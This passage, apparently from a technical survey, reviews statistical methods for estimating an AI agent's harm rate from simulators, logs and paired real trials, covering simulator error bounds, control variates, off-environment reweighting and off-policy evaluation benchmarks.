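| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict the few failures that remained once the position was removed. A policy that scores 0.98 is the closest of the three to an agent that rarely causes harm.

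To get correlations this high, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in reality and in simulation. For each real run, they also averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions close to the real one.

At a correlation of 0.70, the variance formula would allow a saving of about 45%. SureSim saves less, probably because its confidence intervals are guaranteed to hold for any number of trials and must account for the wide range of possible corrected scores.

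They object that Sim2Val lacks that guarantee. Luo and colleagues calculate its intervals with Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires the true variance or an upper bound on it. Sim2Val instead uses a variance estimated from the pairs. If a small set of pairs happens to agree closely, that estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow.

Badithela and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a known average and 100 pairs. As they added simulations, up to 10,000, the control variate intervals missed the true average more often than they should at some confidence levels. Apart from one case at 99% confidence, these intervals were narrower than SureSim's only where they missed too often. A developer with real data wouldn't know the true average, and so couldn't tell whether the intervals were missing it too often.

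Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.99% also makes Chebyshev intervals about 32 times as wide, while SureSim's grow by a factor of roughly four at most. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a small bias from estimating $\beta$ on the same pairs, and suggest estimating it on data from earlier policies instead. This removes the bias, but the variance is still an estimate. Both methods give reasonable estimates of the average, and the dispute is about the intervals.

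Developers may also want to check the results after every few real trials and stop when the answer is clear. Ordinary intervals aren't valid when used this way, because each extra check is another chance to be wrong. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with intervals that remain valid however often the developer checks.

### Who chooses the real trials

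Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, include paired trials in MetaFine, a system for testing robots on delicate tasks. Their protocol prevents a laboratory from choosing easy cases:

1. The platform publishes the range of object positions and other conditions for each task.
2. It draws all the cases at random and decides, also at random, which ones the laboratory has to run on a real robot.
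3. The laboratory scans its workspace, and the platform turns the scan into a simulated scene.
4. The laboratory runs every case in simulation and the chosen ones in reality.
5. The platform calculates the estimate and its confidence interval.

Xu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a robot grasps an E-shaped block. For each of two policies, they ran 1,000 simulations, three sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 further real trials as a reference.

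| Policy | Real trials alone, three sets | Corrected estimates | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for $\pi_0$. These drops are far larger than the simulator can explain. Real and simulated outcomes differed in 19 of the 60 pairs for $\pi_{0.5}$, which gives a correlation of only about 0.32. For $\pi_0$ the correlation is about 0.48. At these correlations, the best coefficient would cut the variance by about 10% and 23% respectively, and the coefficient of 1 used in the paper's formula would increase it. Most of the improvement is probably luck, which is hard to rule out with only three sets. The random selection of cases is the more useful part of the protocol.

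### A known probability in place of a weight

SureSim's formula shows how paired trials relate to the doubly robust estimator. Number all $n+k$ cases together, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if the developer also ran case $i$ in reality and 0 if not. The estimate is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{i=1}^{n+k}\left[G_i + \frac{n+k}{n}\,\xi_i\,(Y_i - G_i)\right].$$

A doubly robust estimate has the same form, but its weight is the ratio of the two agents' action probabilities. Here the weight is 1 divided by the chance that a case gets a real trial, which is $n/(n+k)$. The developer sets that chance, so the weight has no error that could multiply the simulator's errors. The weight also doesn't depend on the episode's length. With 1,000 pairs and 10,000 simulated-only cases, it is 11 whether an episode has one decision or 300.

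*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) describes a method that pairs single steps by resetting the simulator to a recorded state, repeating the recorded action and comparing the results. This method again needs a ratio, weighting each step by how often its state and action occur in reality relative to the simulator.

The correction assumes that the real trials are a random sample of deployment conditions. Luo and colleagues point out that testers often prefer difficult cases. If half of the office agent's live sessions were ambiguous requests, instead of 10%, the average gap between reality and simulation would be 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1. The corrected estimate would be 0.715%, more than twice the true rate. If the testers chose only routine requests, the gap would be zero and the estimate would remain at 0.215%. When testers know how likely they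 were to pick each case, they can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting the sessions. In the first example, each ambiguous session would get a weight of 0.2 and each routine one 1.8.

The simulated-only cases must also come from the same conditions. SureSim's extra simulations used objects from online libraries, because no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists. With $\pi_0$ and four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. This makes the corrected estimate about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. If the library objects are harder to pick up, the estimate is for a different task, and the rectifier can't correct for that.

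As with the doubly robust correction, the simulator must not be trained on the trials used to correct it. In a study of house prices, Song and colleagues found that reusing training data for the correction made confidence intervals too narrow.

Sim2Val and SureSim both estimate averages, so they can estimate a harm rate. Luo and colleagues leave measures of the worst outcomes to future work, but Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the rectifier to quantiles, such as the level of harm that only 5% of episodes exceed.

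Every new version of an agent needs its own real trials, whereas one log or simulator can serve many versions. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed by training a neural network on the results of earlier versions and using its predictions in place of the simulator's. One test used 1,000 results for each of five earlier driving policies and 200 for the newest, with a detailed simulation standing in for real trials. The older results helped cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4%. Using results from the United States to help evaluate a driving policy in Germany cut the variance by 15–20%. The older data only improve the predictions, and the correction still requires trials of the new policy in the conditions where it will operate.

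## How simulator error grows over an episode

The office agent makes one decision per session, so its simulator can err only once per session. Many agents make dozens or hundreds of decisions in an episode, and a simulator bases each prediction on its earlier ones. A developer who can't run paired trials needs to know how far a small error at each step could shift the estimated harm rate.

### The simulation lemma

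The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), a paper on how agents can explore unfamiliar environments. One way to measure the error of a single step is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that reality and the simulator give to any event. Suppose this difference is at most $e$ for every situation and action. A short proof for harm rates follows the reasoning of Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*:

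1. Start a real episode and a simulated one from the same opening situation, with the same agent.
2. Two distributions that differ by at most $e$ overlap by at least $1-e$. It is therefore possible to draw the two next situations together so that they are identical with probability at least $1-e$.
3. The episodes then stay identical for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$.
4. One episode can contain a harm that the other lacks only if they have separated.

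This gives

$$|\hat h - h| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H \;\le\; He.$$

A cost that adds up over the episode can be further off, because an early separation affects every later step. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation and action. By step $t$ the simulator has made $t-1$ predictions, so the expected cost of that step is off by at most $(t-1)e$. Over the whole episode this comes to

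$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}(t-1)\,e = \frac{eH(H-1)}{2}.$$

If episodes become twice as long, the limit for the harm rate doubles and the limit for the total cost roughly quadruples.

Lobel and Parr point out that the second limit can exceed the largest possible total when episodes are long. With $e = 0.001$ and 10,000 steps, the limit on the error is about 50,000, but the total can't exceed 10,000. Their own limit is 9,000, and they construct a case where the error reaches it exactly. The harm rate has a similar worst case. If every step carries a 0.1% chance of harm and the simulator omits that chance, then after 100 steps the true harm rate is 9.5% and the simulated one is zero.

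### Why rare harms need relative accuracy

With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the lemma bounds the error at 0.1. If the true harm rate is 0.003, the simulated rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.1, which is more than thirty times the true rate. To guarantee a simulated rate within 10% of the true rate, the developer would need $e$ to be about 0.000003.

A more useful limit for rare harms uses relative errors. The opening situations and the agent's choices are the same in reality and in the simulator, so the two probabilities of a trajectory differ only by the environment's part:

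$$\frac{\hat p(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

If every factor on every harmful path lies between $1-\Delta$ and $1+\Delta$, adding up the harmful paths gives

$$(1-\Delta)^H\,h \;\le\; \hat h \;\le\; (1+\Delta)^H\,h.$$

If a simulator's probability for each step is within 1% of the true value, its probability for a 100-step path can be anywhere from $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ to $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$ times the true value. A true rate of 0.3% could therefore appear as anything from 0.11% to 0.81%. These extremes occur only if all the errors are in the same direction. If each step's error were randomly 1% too high or too low, the errors would mostly offset each other, and the probability of a typical path would be off by about 10%.

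The simulator doesn't need to be accurate about paths that never lead to harm. But the steps that matter most are often rare, which makes it hard to estimate their probabilities with a small relative error. A relative error of 1% takes about 10,000 occurrences of the event. The office log contains only 80 harms from acting at once, so the 4% estimate has a relative error of about 11%.

Kearns and Singh's proof already contains the relative version, but applies it only to transitions above a certain probability. For rarer transitions, it bounds only their total contribution. A harm that depends on a one-in-a-thousand event would usually involve these rarer transitions, for which the proof does not guarantee relative accuracy.

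### Which errors matter

Both limits assume the worst about every step. The lemma also has an exact form, which Jamieson gives in lecture slides for a course at the University of Washington. Adapted to a harm rate, it is

$$h - \hat h = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-\hat P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $V(s')$ is the true chance that the episode contains a harm once it has reached $s'$, and the average is over the situations and actions in simulated rollouts. An error doesn't change the estimated harm rate if it only replaces one situation with another that is equally dangerous. Suppose $e$ is again 0.001 over 100 steps, but each error replaces a situation with one whose risk differs by at most one percentage point. The estimated harm rate is then off by at most 0.1 percentage points instead of 10.

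Because the average is taken over simulated situations, errors also affect where later errors occur. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on predicting drone flight, describes this process step by step. The second prediction starts from a state that the first error has already shifted, the third from a state shifted twice, and so on. After enough steps, the simulator is predicting from states unlike any in its training data, where its one-step errors are probably larger. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the total error into two parts, one from the simulator's wrong responses in situations the agent really would reach and the other from simulating situations it would not reach.

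The lemma's $e$ is a maximum over all situations and actions, which nobody can measure. A developer can measure the average error on the old agent's log, but the new agent may spend more time in situations where the simulator is less accurate. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error and adds a term for the difference between the two agents' policies. In the office example, the simulator's average one-step error is 0.04 percentage points on the old agent's log and 0.1 points on the new agent's sessions.

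A simulator can also be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, as Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) note in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. They also give an example of the reverse, in which a television in the background shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the images badly but can evaluate every policy perfectly. Held-out likelihood would penalise that simulator for leaving out something irrelevant to risk.

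Some errors cancel when a developer compares two agents in the same simulator. If the office simulator's risk for a routine request were also 0.2% instead of 0.1%, both agents' estimated harm rates would rise by 0.09 points and the difference between them would stay the same. Errors don't cancel in situations that one agent reaches more often than the other, which is why the simulator's estimate of the increase in harm from the old office agent to the new one was less than half the true figure. The error is smaller for two similar agents, but so is the true increase. For a version that acts at once on 25% of ambiguous requests instead of 20%, the true increase is 0.0175 points and the simulator's estimate is 0.01 points too low.

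### When the simulator helps to choose the agent

A developer who simulates 30 candidate agents and releases the one with the lowest simulated harm rate is likely to choose one whose harm rate the simulator underestimates, even if the simulator is unbiased on average. Suppose all 30 agents cause harm in 0.3% of episodes, and the simulator's error varies randomly between them, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The chosen agent will then appear to cause harm in only about 0.1% of episodes.

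Training an agent inside the simulator searches for such mistakes far more thoroughly. Dann and colleagues describe how a strong learning algorithm finds small inaccuracies in the simulator and exploits them for an artificially high score, then fails in the real world. If the score rewards the absence of harm, training will favour actions whose harms the simulator leaves out.

If every candidate's simulated harm rate is within $G$ of its true rate, the true rate of the chosen agent is at most $2G$ above that of the best candidate. In the worst case, the simulator overstates the best candidate's rate by $G$ and understates the chosen agent's by $G$. This limits how bad the choice can be, but the chosen agent's simulated rate is still likely to be too low. Evaluating the chosen agent with a second simulator, fitted to a separate part of the log, would remove the part of this bias that comes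 from random errors, but not the part that comes from mistakes both simulators share.

Dann and colleagues propose to look for the exploitable mistakes deliberately. They treat simulator training as a game in which an adversary searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest gap between real and simulated value, and the simulator is then improved to reduce that gap:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|,$$

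where $M$ is the real environment and $\hat M$ the simulator. They show that finding the adversary's policy is itself an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is an estimate of the simulator's one-step error. In control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, it improves the simulator with new real data from the places the adversary finds. For an agent that can cause irreversible harm, those may be exactly the places a developer wants to avoid.

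### Measurements of compounding error

In physical systems, the growth of errors depends largely on whether the system dampens or amplifies small differences. Suppose two states a distance $d$ apart lead to next states at most $Ld$ apart. With a one-step error of at most $\epsilon$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this rate of growth and credits it to a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues. Over 100 steps, the limit is about 10 times the one-step error if $L$ is 0.9, 100 times if $L$ is 1, and about 138,000 times if $L$ is 1.1.

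*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) reports this pattern in neural networks fitted to artificial systems described by three numbers. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, grew quickly in systems close to instability, and grew too fast to plot in unstable ones. The system's behaviour mattered more than the type of network or the details of its training. An office agent's environment probably contains both stable and unstable behaviour. For example, a user can bring an episode back on course by correcting a mistake in a draft, but nobody can undo an email sent to the wrong person.

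Recent measurements mostly come from video simulators of robots, and many of these tests replay recorded actions. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between simulated and real success rates for six robot policies, each tested on the same 90 sessions. Replay is an easier test than running the policy in the simulator, because a wrong image can't change the policy's next action.

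At the company X Square Robot, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WALL-SS*, let the policies react to the simulated images. They ran five versions of a policy on six tasks, 20 times each, both in reality and in the simulator:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 240 | 28 |
| Real failure | 45 | 287 |

The simulator got 73 of the 600 outcomes wrong, but its overall success rate was only 2.8 points too high because wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures largely offset each other. They would not offset each other if failures were rare. If a robot failed in 0.3% of real episodes, and the simulator got the same shares of successes and failures wrong as it did here, it would turn about a tenth of the successes into failures. Its estimated failure rate would then be almost 11%.

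The simulator in *WALL-SS* overestimated success most when the robot had to make contact with an object, by 8 points. *WALL-SS* suggests that this is because people who record demonstrations mostly succeed, so a simulator can learn that closing the gripper picks up the object even when there is a visible gap between them. The developers added failed attempts and human corrections to the training data to reduce this effect.

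Other simulators show the same tendency more strongly. *DreamTrue* (2026) finds that earlier simulators often generate a successful ending after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their predictions gives about 18% for a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time and about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time, so the error is largest for the worst policies. The "real" outcomes in this test came from a conventional physics simulator. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), the tasks were easier in both simulators than in reality, although the comparison had only five real runs per task and policy.

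But simulators are sometimes too pessimistic. In *Mem-World* (2026), simulated success rates were generally lower than real ones by a similar amount on each of five tasks, so the correlation between them was still 0.97. The older Ctrl-World had a lower correlation, 0.85, mainly because its simulated success rates dropped sharply on long tasks.

*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) has the closest test to estimating a rare harm, because the outcome it measured was also rare. Its reported percentages imply that the robots succeeded in only 9 of 105 real episodes. The paper's simulator produced 10 successes, but only 3 of them were in episodes that really succeeded. Another simulator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, produced 3 successes, all in episodes that really failed. A simulator can therefore produce a nearly correct total while doing poorly at predicting which episodes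 have the rare outcome, and that total may not stay accurate when the policy changes.

Software simulators have the further problem that much of what changes is invisible. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can alter the computer without producing any informative output. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that the full state may be too large for a language model's prompt, so the prompt may omit information that the next response depends on. If the simulator loses track of the deletion, it may return the file's contents ten steps later, and the simulated episode may end without the data loss that should have occurred.

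### Short rollouts

The simplest remedy is to start rollouts from real situations in the log and stop them after a few steps. With $e = 0.001$ and five steps, the error is at most 0.5 percentage points instead of 10. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how this prevents errors from building up during agent training. An agent can learn from fragments, but a harm rate concerns whole episodes. Fragments that start from the log show how often harm follows within five steps of situations that the *old* agent reached. To get the new agent's harm rate, the developer has to reweight the starting situations or join the fragments, as Goli and colleagues do with their diffusion segments. When fragments are joined, errors can pass from one to the next.

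Short rollouts aren't always best even for training. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), robot policies trained on simulated rollouts of 50 steps did better than those trained on 10 or 25.

Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, replay logged steps instead of predicting new ones. They group the logged steps by situation, draw one that matches the current situation, and accept or reject it so that actions occur as often as the agent would choose them. The simulation stops when no matching steps are left. They used it to simulate agents that are still learning, in a small grid world where a neural network grouped similar observations. Their method ran for 16 rounds of training with an error of 0.20, while cruder replay methods ran for all 50 rounds with errors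 between 1.1 and 1.5. A language model agent's transcripts hardly ever repeat, so a version that required exact matches would stop almost immediately.

### Ensembles that flag disagreement

A developer can also fit several simulators and check where their predictions differ. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such *ensembles* among the main defences against compounding error. They detect errors caused by too little data. Five models fitted to different resamples of the office log would typically estimate that acting at once carries a risk of around 4%, give or take 0.4 percentage points. But if all five lack the same information or share the same wrong assumption, they can give the same wrong estimate, such as 2%. Developers most need estimates of uncertainty when conditions differ from the training data, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that these estimates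 can get worse in those conditions.

A developer still has to decide how to count flagged episodes in the risk estimate. Kearns and Singh's algorithm sends every path that leaves the well-explored situations to a single "unknown" state with no reward. A developer could do the same, counting the unknown state as harmful for a high estimate and as harmless for a low one. If the old office agent had always asked first, the ensemble would ideally flag the 5% of sessions in which the new agent acts at once. With accurate predictions for the other sessions, the two estimates would be 5.115% and 0.115%, the same range a developer could get from the log without a simulator.

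### Reweighting the simulator's steps

Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell (2021), in *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization*, keep the flawed simulator and reweight what it produces. Ordinary importance weighting corrects for a change of agent in the same environment. *Off-environment evaluation* corrects for a change of environment with the same agent, so the agent's probabilities cancel and the environment's remain:

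$$h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[Y(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\zeta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad \zeta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

In the office simulator, a harm after the agent acts immediately has a weight of 4%/2% = 2. Such harms occur in 0.1% of simulated sessions, so counting them twice adds 0.1 percentage points and raises the estimate from 0.215% to the true 0.315%.

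The developer doesn't know $P$, so Katdare and colleagues estimate the weight from two other ratios:

$$\zeta(s'\mid s,a) = \frac{d_{\text{real}}(s,a,s')}{d_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s')}\Big/\frac{d_{\text{real}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{sim}}(s,a)}.$$

The first ratio compares how often a complete step occurs in the real and simulated data. The second removes the part of that difference caused by situations and actions occurring at different rates. A neural network learns each ratio from examples, so the method needs neither the old agent's action probabilities nor real trials of the new agent.

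These weights are much less extreme than ratios between agents, provided the simulator is fairly good. If every step of a 20-step episode had the error that the office simulator makes about acting at once, the mean squared weight would be about 1.5. The mean squared ratio between the two office agents' action probabilities over 20 ambiguous decisions was 7,500. If the weights waste rollouts, the developer can run more of them.

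The hard part is estimating the ratios. Katdare and colleagues prove that the error in the ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of real steps, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Their upper bound on the final error grows exponentially with the length of the episode because errors multiply across steps, as in the relative version of the simulation lemma. For example, if each step's weight is 1% too high, the estimated harm rate over 100 steps is 2.7 times the true rate. Reweighting also cannot account for harms that the simulator never produces.

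In simulated tests, which included balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm, the method's estimates tracked true performance across a range of policies. Ordinary importance sampling, tested in the grid world and on the pole, worked well only for policies close to the one that had collected the data. The corrected estimates became less accurate as the real and simulated environments differed more. On a real robot arm, the simulator's estimate of the average score was off by about 30%, and the correction reduced the error to about 20%.

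## Which estimators came closest in reinforcement learning benchmarks

Benchmarks run many methods on the same logs, taken from games and simulated robots where researchers can measure the true value. By contrast, error bounds describe the worst case, and researchers who introduce a method usually choose the conditions they test it under.

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimators in eight environments, in a study they revised in 2021. Two of the environments are small graphs, one of which hides part of the situation from the estimator. Three are versions of the hill-climbing car problem, two are grids with holes to avoid, and one is the Atari racing game Enduro. Four of the estimators are forms of importance sampling. Eight are *direct methods*, which fit a model and report its prediction. The other 21 are hybrids, which combine seven of the direct methods with a doubly robust, weighted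 doubly robust or MAGIC correction.

### Fitted Q evaluation

The most successful direct method was *fitted Q evaluation*, which learns the chance that harm is still to come without predicting the situations in between. For a harm rate, it works as follows:

1. Start with a prediction of zero, $\hat Q_0(s,a) = 0$, for every situation and action.
2. Give each logged step a target, with $r_t = 1$ if the episode's first harm happens at that step:

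$$y_t = r_t + (1-r_t)\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s_{t+1})\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1},a).$$

3. Fit a new function $\hat Q_k$ that predicts these targets from $s_t$ and $a_t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle, then average them over the opening situations and the new agent's choices there.

Suppose an office session consists of two ambiguous requests. After one round, the predictions cover only immediate harm, which is 0.5% for asking first and 4% for acting at once. The new agent chooses each half the time, so its risk on the last request is 2.25%. The next round adds the last request's risk to the predictions for the first, which gives 0.5% + 99.5% × 2.25% = 2.74% for asking and 4% + 96% × 2.25% = 6.16% for acting. The average is 4.45%, the correct chance of at least one harm in the session.

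The method uses the new agent's probabilities in step 2, so it needs neither importance weights nor the old agent's probabilities. It still needs coverage, because the fitted function can only extrapolate where there is no data. Errors from each round also carry into the next, and Voloshin and colleagues found that with neural networks the predictions typically never fully converged.

### No overall winner

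Voloshin and colleagues counted how often each estimator's error came within 10% of the lowest, measuring error as the mean squared error divided by the square of the true value. The published percentages correspond to 473 test conditions, almost two-thirds of them in problems small enough to store every situation in a table.

| Estimator | Near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
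| Fitted Q evaluation alone | 23.7% |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 19.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust with fitted Q evaluation | 17.8% |
| Learned simulator alone | 6.6% |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 6.3% |
| Per-decision weighted importance sampling | 4.7% |
| MAGIC with a learned simulator | 3.8% |
| The old policy's average | 2.5% |
| Doubly robust with a learned simulator | 1.3% |

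The leading estimator was near the top in fewer than a third of the conditions, and Voloshin and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. In Enduro, which has hundreds of decisions per episode, no direct method convincingly beat the old policy's average. The percentages don't show how badly an estimator did when it wasn't near the top. Voloshin and colleagues recommend per-decision weighted importance sampling as the best of its family, although it was near the top less often than the ordinary version.

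### When hybrids lost and when they won

A hybrid's advantage depended mainly on how random the environment was and how good the model was. For fitted Q evaluation, the shares near the top were:

| Conditions | Alone | Doubly robust | Weighted doubly robust | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long episodes, very different policies, random environment | 31.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 25.0% |
| The same without randomness | 15.8% | 17.5% | 29.8% | 28.1% |
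| Model too simple for the task | 0% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 24.5% |
| Adequate model, good logging probabilities | 8.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 11.1% |

Randomness makes hybrid estimators less accurate because their weights magnify it, as Jiang and Li's variance formula predicts. Direct methods also often beat their doubly robust versions when the log was small, but the gap closed as the log grew. When the model couldn't represent the task, the correction from real outcomes improved the estimate despite adding variance.

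Hybrids also did worse when researchers had to estimate the logging policy from little data. In the grid world with images, they were less accurate than direct methods when the log was small, but recovered as it grew. The percentages for poorly estimated logging policies are less clear. One direct method was near the top in 20% of these conditions and its hybrids in at most 6.7%, but the hybrids of fitted Q evaluation did better than fitted Q evaluation alone.

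When an AI agent deals with people, its users respond unpredictably, which favours direct methods, and any model of them will leave things out, which favours hybrids. MAGIC did reasonably well under both conditions, but it chooses its mixture using a confidence interval that is unreliable when harms are rare.

### Different policies or longer episodes

Voloshin and colleagues also challenge the common belief that long episodes are the main source of error. They report that lengthening the episodes made estimates about 10 times worse, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times worse. The test used 50 logged episodes in one small graph, where the old policy chose a particular action 10% of the time. The new policy chose it 12.46% of the time in the first two columns and 90% in the last. The errors, relative to the squared true value, were:

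| Estimator | 10 decisions, similar policies | 100 decisions, similar policies | 10 decisions, different policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.0018 | 0.060 | 0.66 |
| Learned simulator | 0.0019 | 0.056 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.00056 | 0.017 | 1.0 |
| Per-decision weighted importance sampling | 0.0014 | 0.00049 | 0.97 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 0.0016 | 0.00047 | 0.014 |

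The changes vary a lot between methods, and two estimators improved with longer episodes. Marginalised importance sampling performed best with different policies, but the task suits it because the next position depends only on the latest action and the time.

The comparison is also uneven. Voloshin and colleagues gave the two changes the same largest possible importance weight, about 3.5 billion ($1.246^{100} \approx 9^{10}$), but the weights that actually occur are very different. The mean squared weight is about 2 for 100 decisions with similar policies and about 1.2 billion for 10 decisions with different ones. The 50 episodes are therefore as informative as about 26 in the first case and practically useless in the second. The test shows that many small differences do much less damage than a few large ones, which is encouraging for a developer whose new agent differs only slightly from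 the old one at each step.

### The DOPE benchmark

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a set of harder tasks in which simulated robots choose continuous movements. Each task has between 10 and 96 policies, and at least 1,000 episodes per policy establish the true values. The benchmark measures absolute error, rank correlation and regret. Regret at 5, for example, is the difference in value between the best policy overall and the best of the five policies an estimator ranks highest.

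DOPE has two halves, which take their logs from existing collections. In the RL Unplugged half, the logs come from agents at every stage of learning, and the policies to be evaluated learned from those same logs, so coverage is good. In the D4RL half, the logs come from sources such as human demonstrations, random behaviour and a single expert, and most of the policies learned separately. The medians over tasks were:

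| Estimator | Absolute error, RL Unplugged | Rank correlation, RL Unplugged | Regret at 5, RL Unplugged | Rank correlation, D4RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive simulator | 9.7 | 0.90 | 0.04 | not tested |
| Fitted Q evaluation, distributional version | 12.7 | 0.69 | 0.11 | not tested |
| Fitted Q evaluation, standard version | 27.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Standard simulator | 30.1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | not tested |
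| Weighted doubly robust | 24.6 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Importance sampling | 44.3 | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

No estimator came close to perfect on any measure, and on the D4RL logs even the best rankings were only slightly better than chance. The doubly robust estimator used fitted Q evaluation as its model. Fu and colleagues did not test a doubly robust estimator built on the autoregressive simulator, so DOPE doesn't show whether correcting its best method with real outcomes would have improved it.

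When the autoregressive simulator did badly, it gave all policies similar values, whereas fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated the value of poor policies. If fitted Q evaluation made a similar error with harm rates, it would make the most dangerous agents look much safer than they are.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) warns that a high average rank correlation can hide a poor choice of policy, and DOPE contains an example. On the humanoid running task, importance sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91, yet the best of its five top-ranked policies fell short of the best policy overall by 31% of the gap between the worst and best policies.

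Importance sampling may do better outside DOPE. In that benchmark, Fu and colleagues had to estimate the logging probabilities, and they added artificial noise to deterministic policies. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used more varied and more random policies and found that per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimates were more accurate than they had been in DOPE. It adds that online shops and music services can easily record their systems' action probabilities. The same is true for many language model agents.

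### Why learned simulators failed in one study and led in another

Voloshin and colleagues found that learned simulators were among the worst direct methods, but an autoregressive simulator performed best on half of the DOPE benchmark. The type of model explains part of the difference. Replacing the standard simulator with the autoregressive one cut the median error by two-thirds on the same DOPE logs. Voloshin and colleagues used much simpler networks, with layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units for the hill-climbing car.

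The data and tasks differed too. Each of Voloshin and colleagues' logs came from a single old policy, and in the hardest tasks a simulator would have had to predict images. The RL Unplugged logs cover a wide range of behaviour, and a simulator has to predict only 5 to 67 numbers. Simulators also did better in Voloshin and colleagues' smallest problems. With short episodes and very different policies, they were near the top in 20.3% of conditions.

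The two studies are therefore compatible. A simulator can be the best estimator when the model is flexible enough, the log covers what the new policy does, and the situation can be described compactly. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes another learned simulator, the energy-based transition model, as the best method on DOPE at the time.

Language model agents are further from these favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues used a diffusion simulator to estimate the success rate of one agent, and the estimate was 50.8% when the true rate was 16.5%. Across five versions of that agent, the true rate fell to 6.5% and the estimate fell to 36.4%, and the estimates ranked only one pair of versions in the wrong order. In another test, the estimate was 54.1% for an agent that never succeeded.

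### Settings that nobody can tune without the answer

Fitted Q evaluation and learned simulators both require choices about network size, learning rate and training time. Machine learning developers usually try several settings and keep the one that predicts held-out data best, but in off-policy evaluation the held-out data contain no outcomes for the new policy. Voloshin and colleagues called a search over settings infeasible for this reason and took their settings from publications, released code or the methods' inventors. Fu and colleagues tuned one estimator using the true values on one task, which a developer with an unreleased agent can't do.

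Checking fitted Q evaluation's predictions against its own targets on held-out steps seems a natural substitute. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain why it fails. With $\hat V$ for the average of $\hat Q$ over the new agent's choices, and zero once a harm has occurred,

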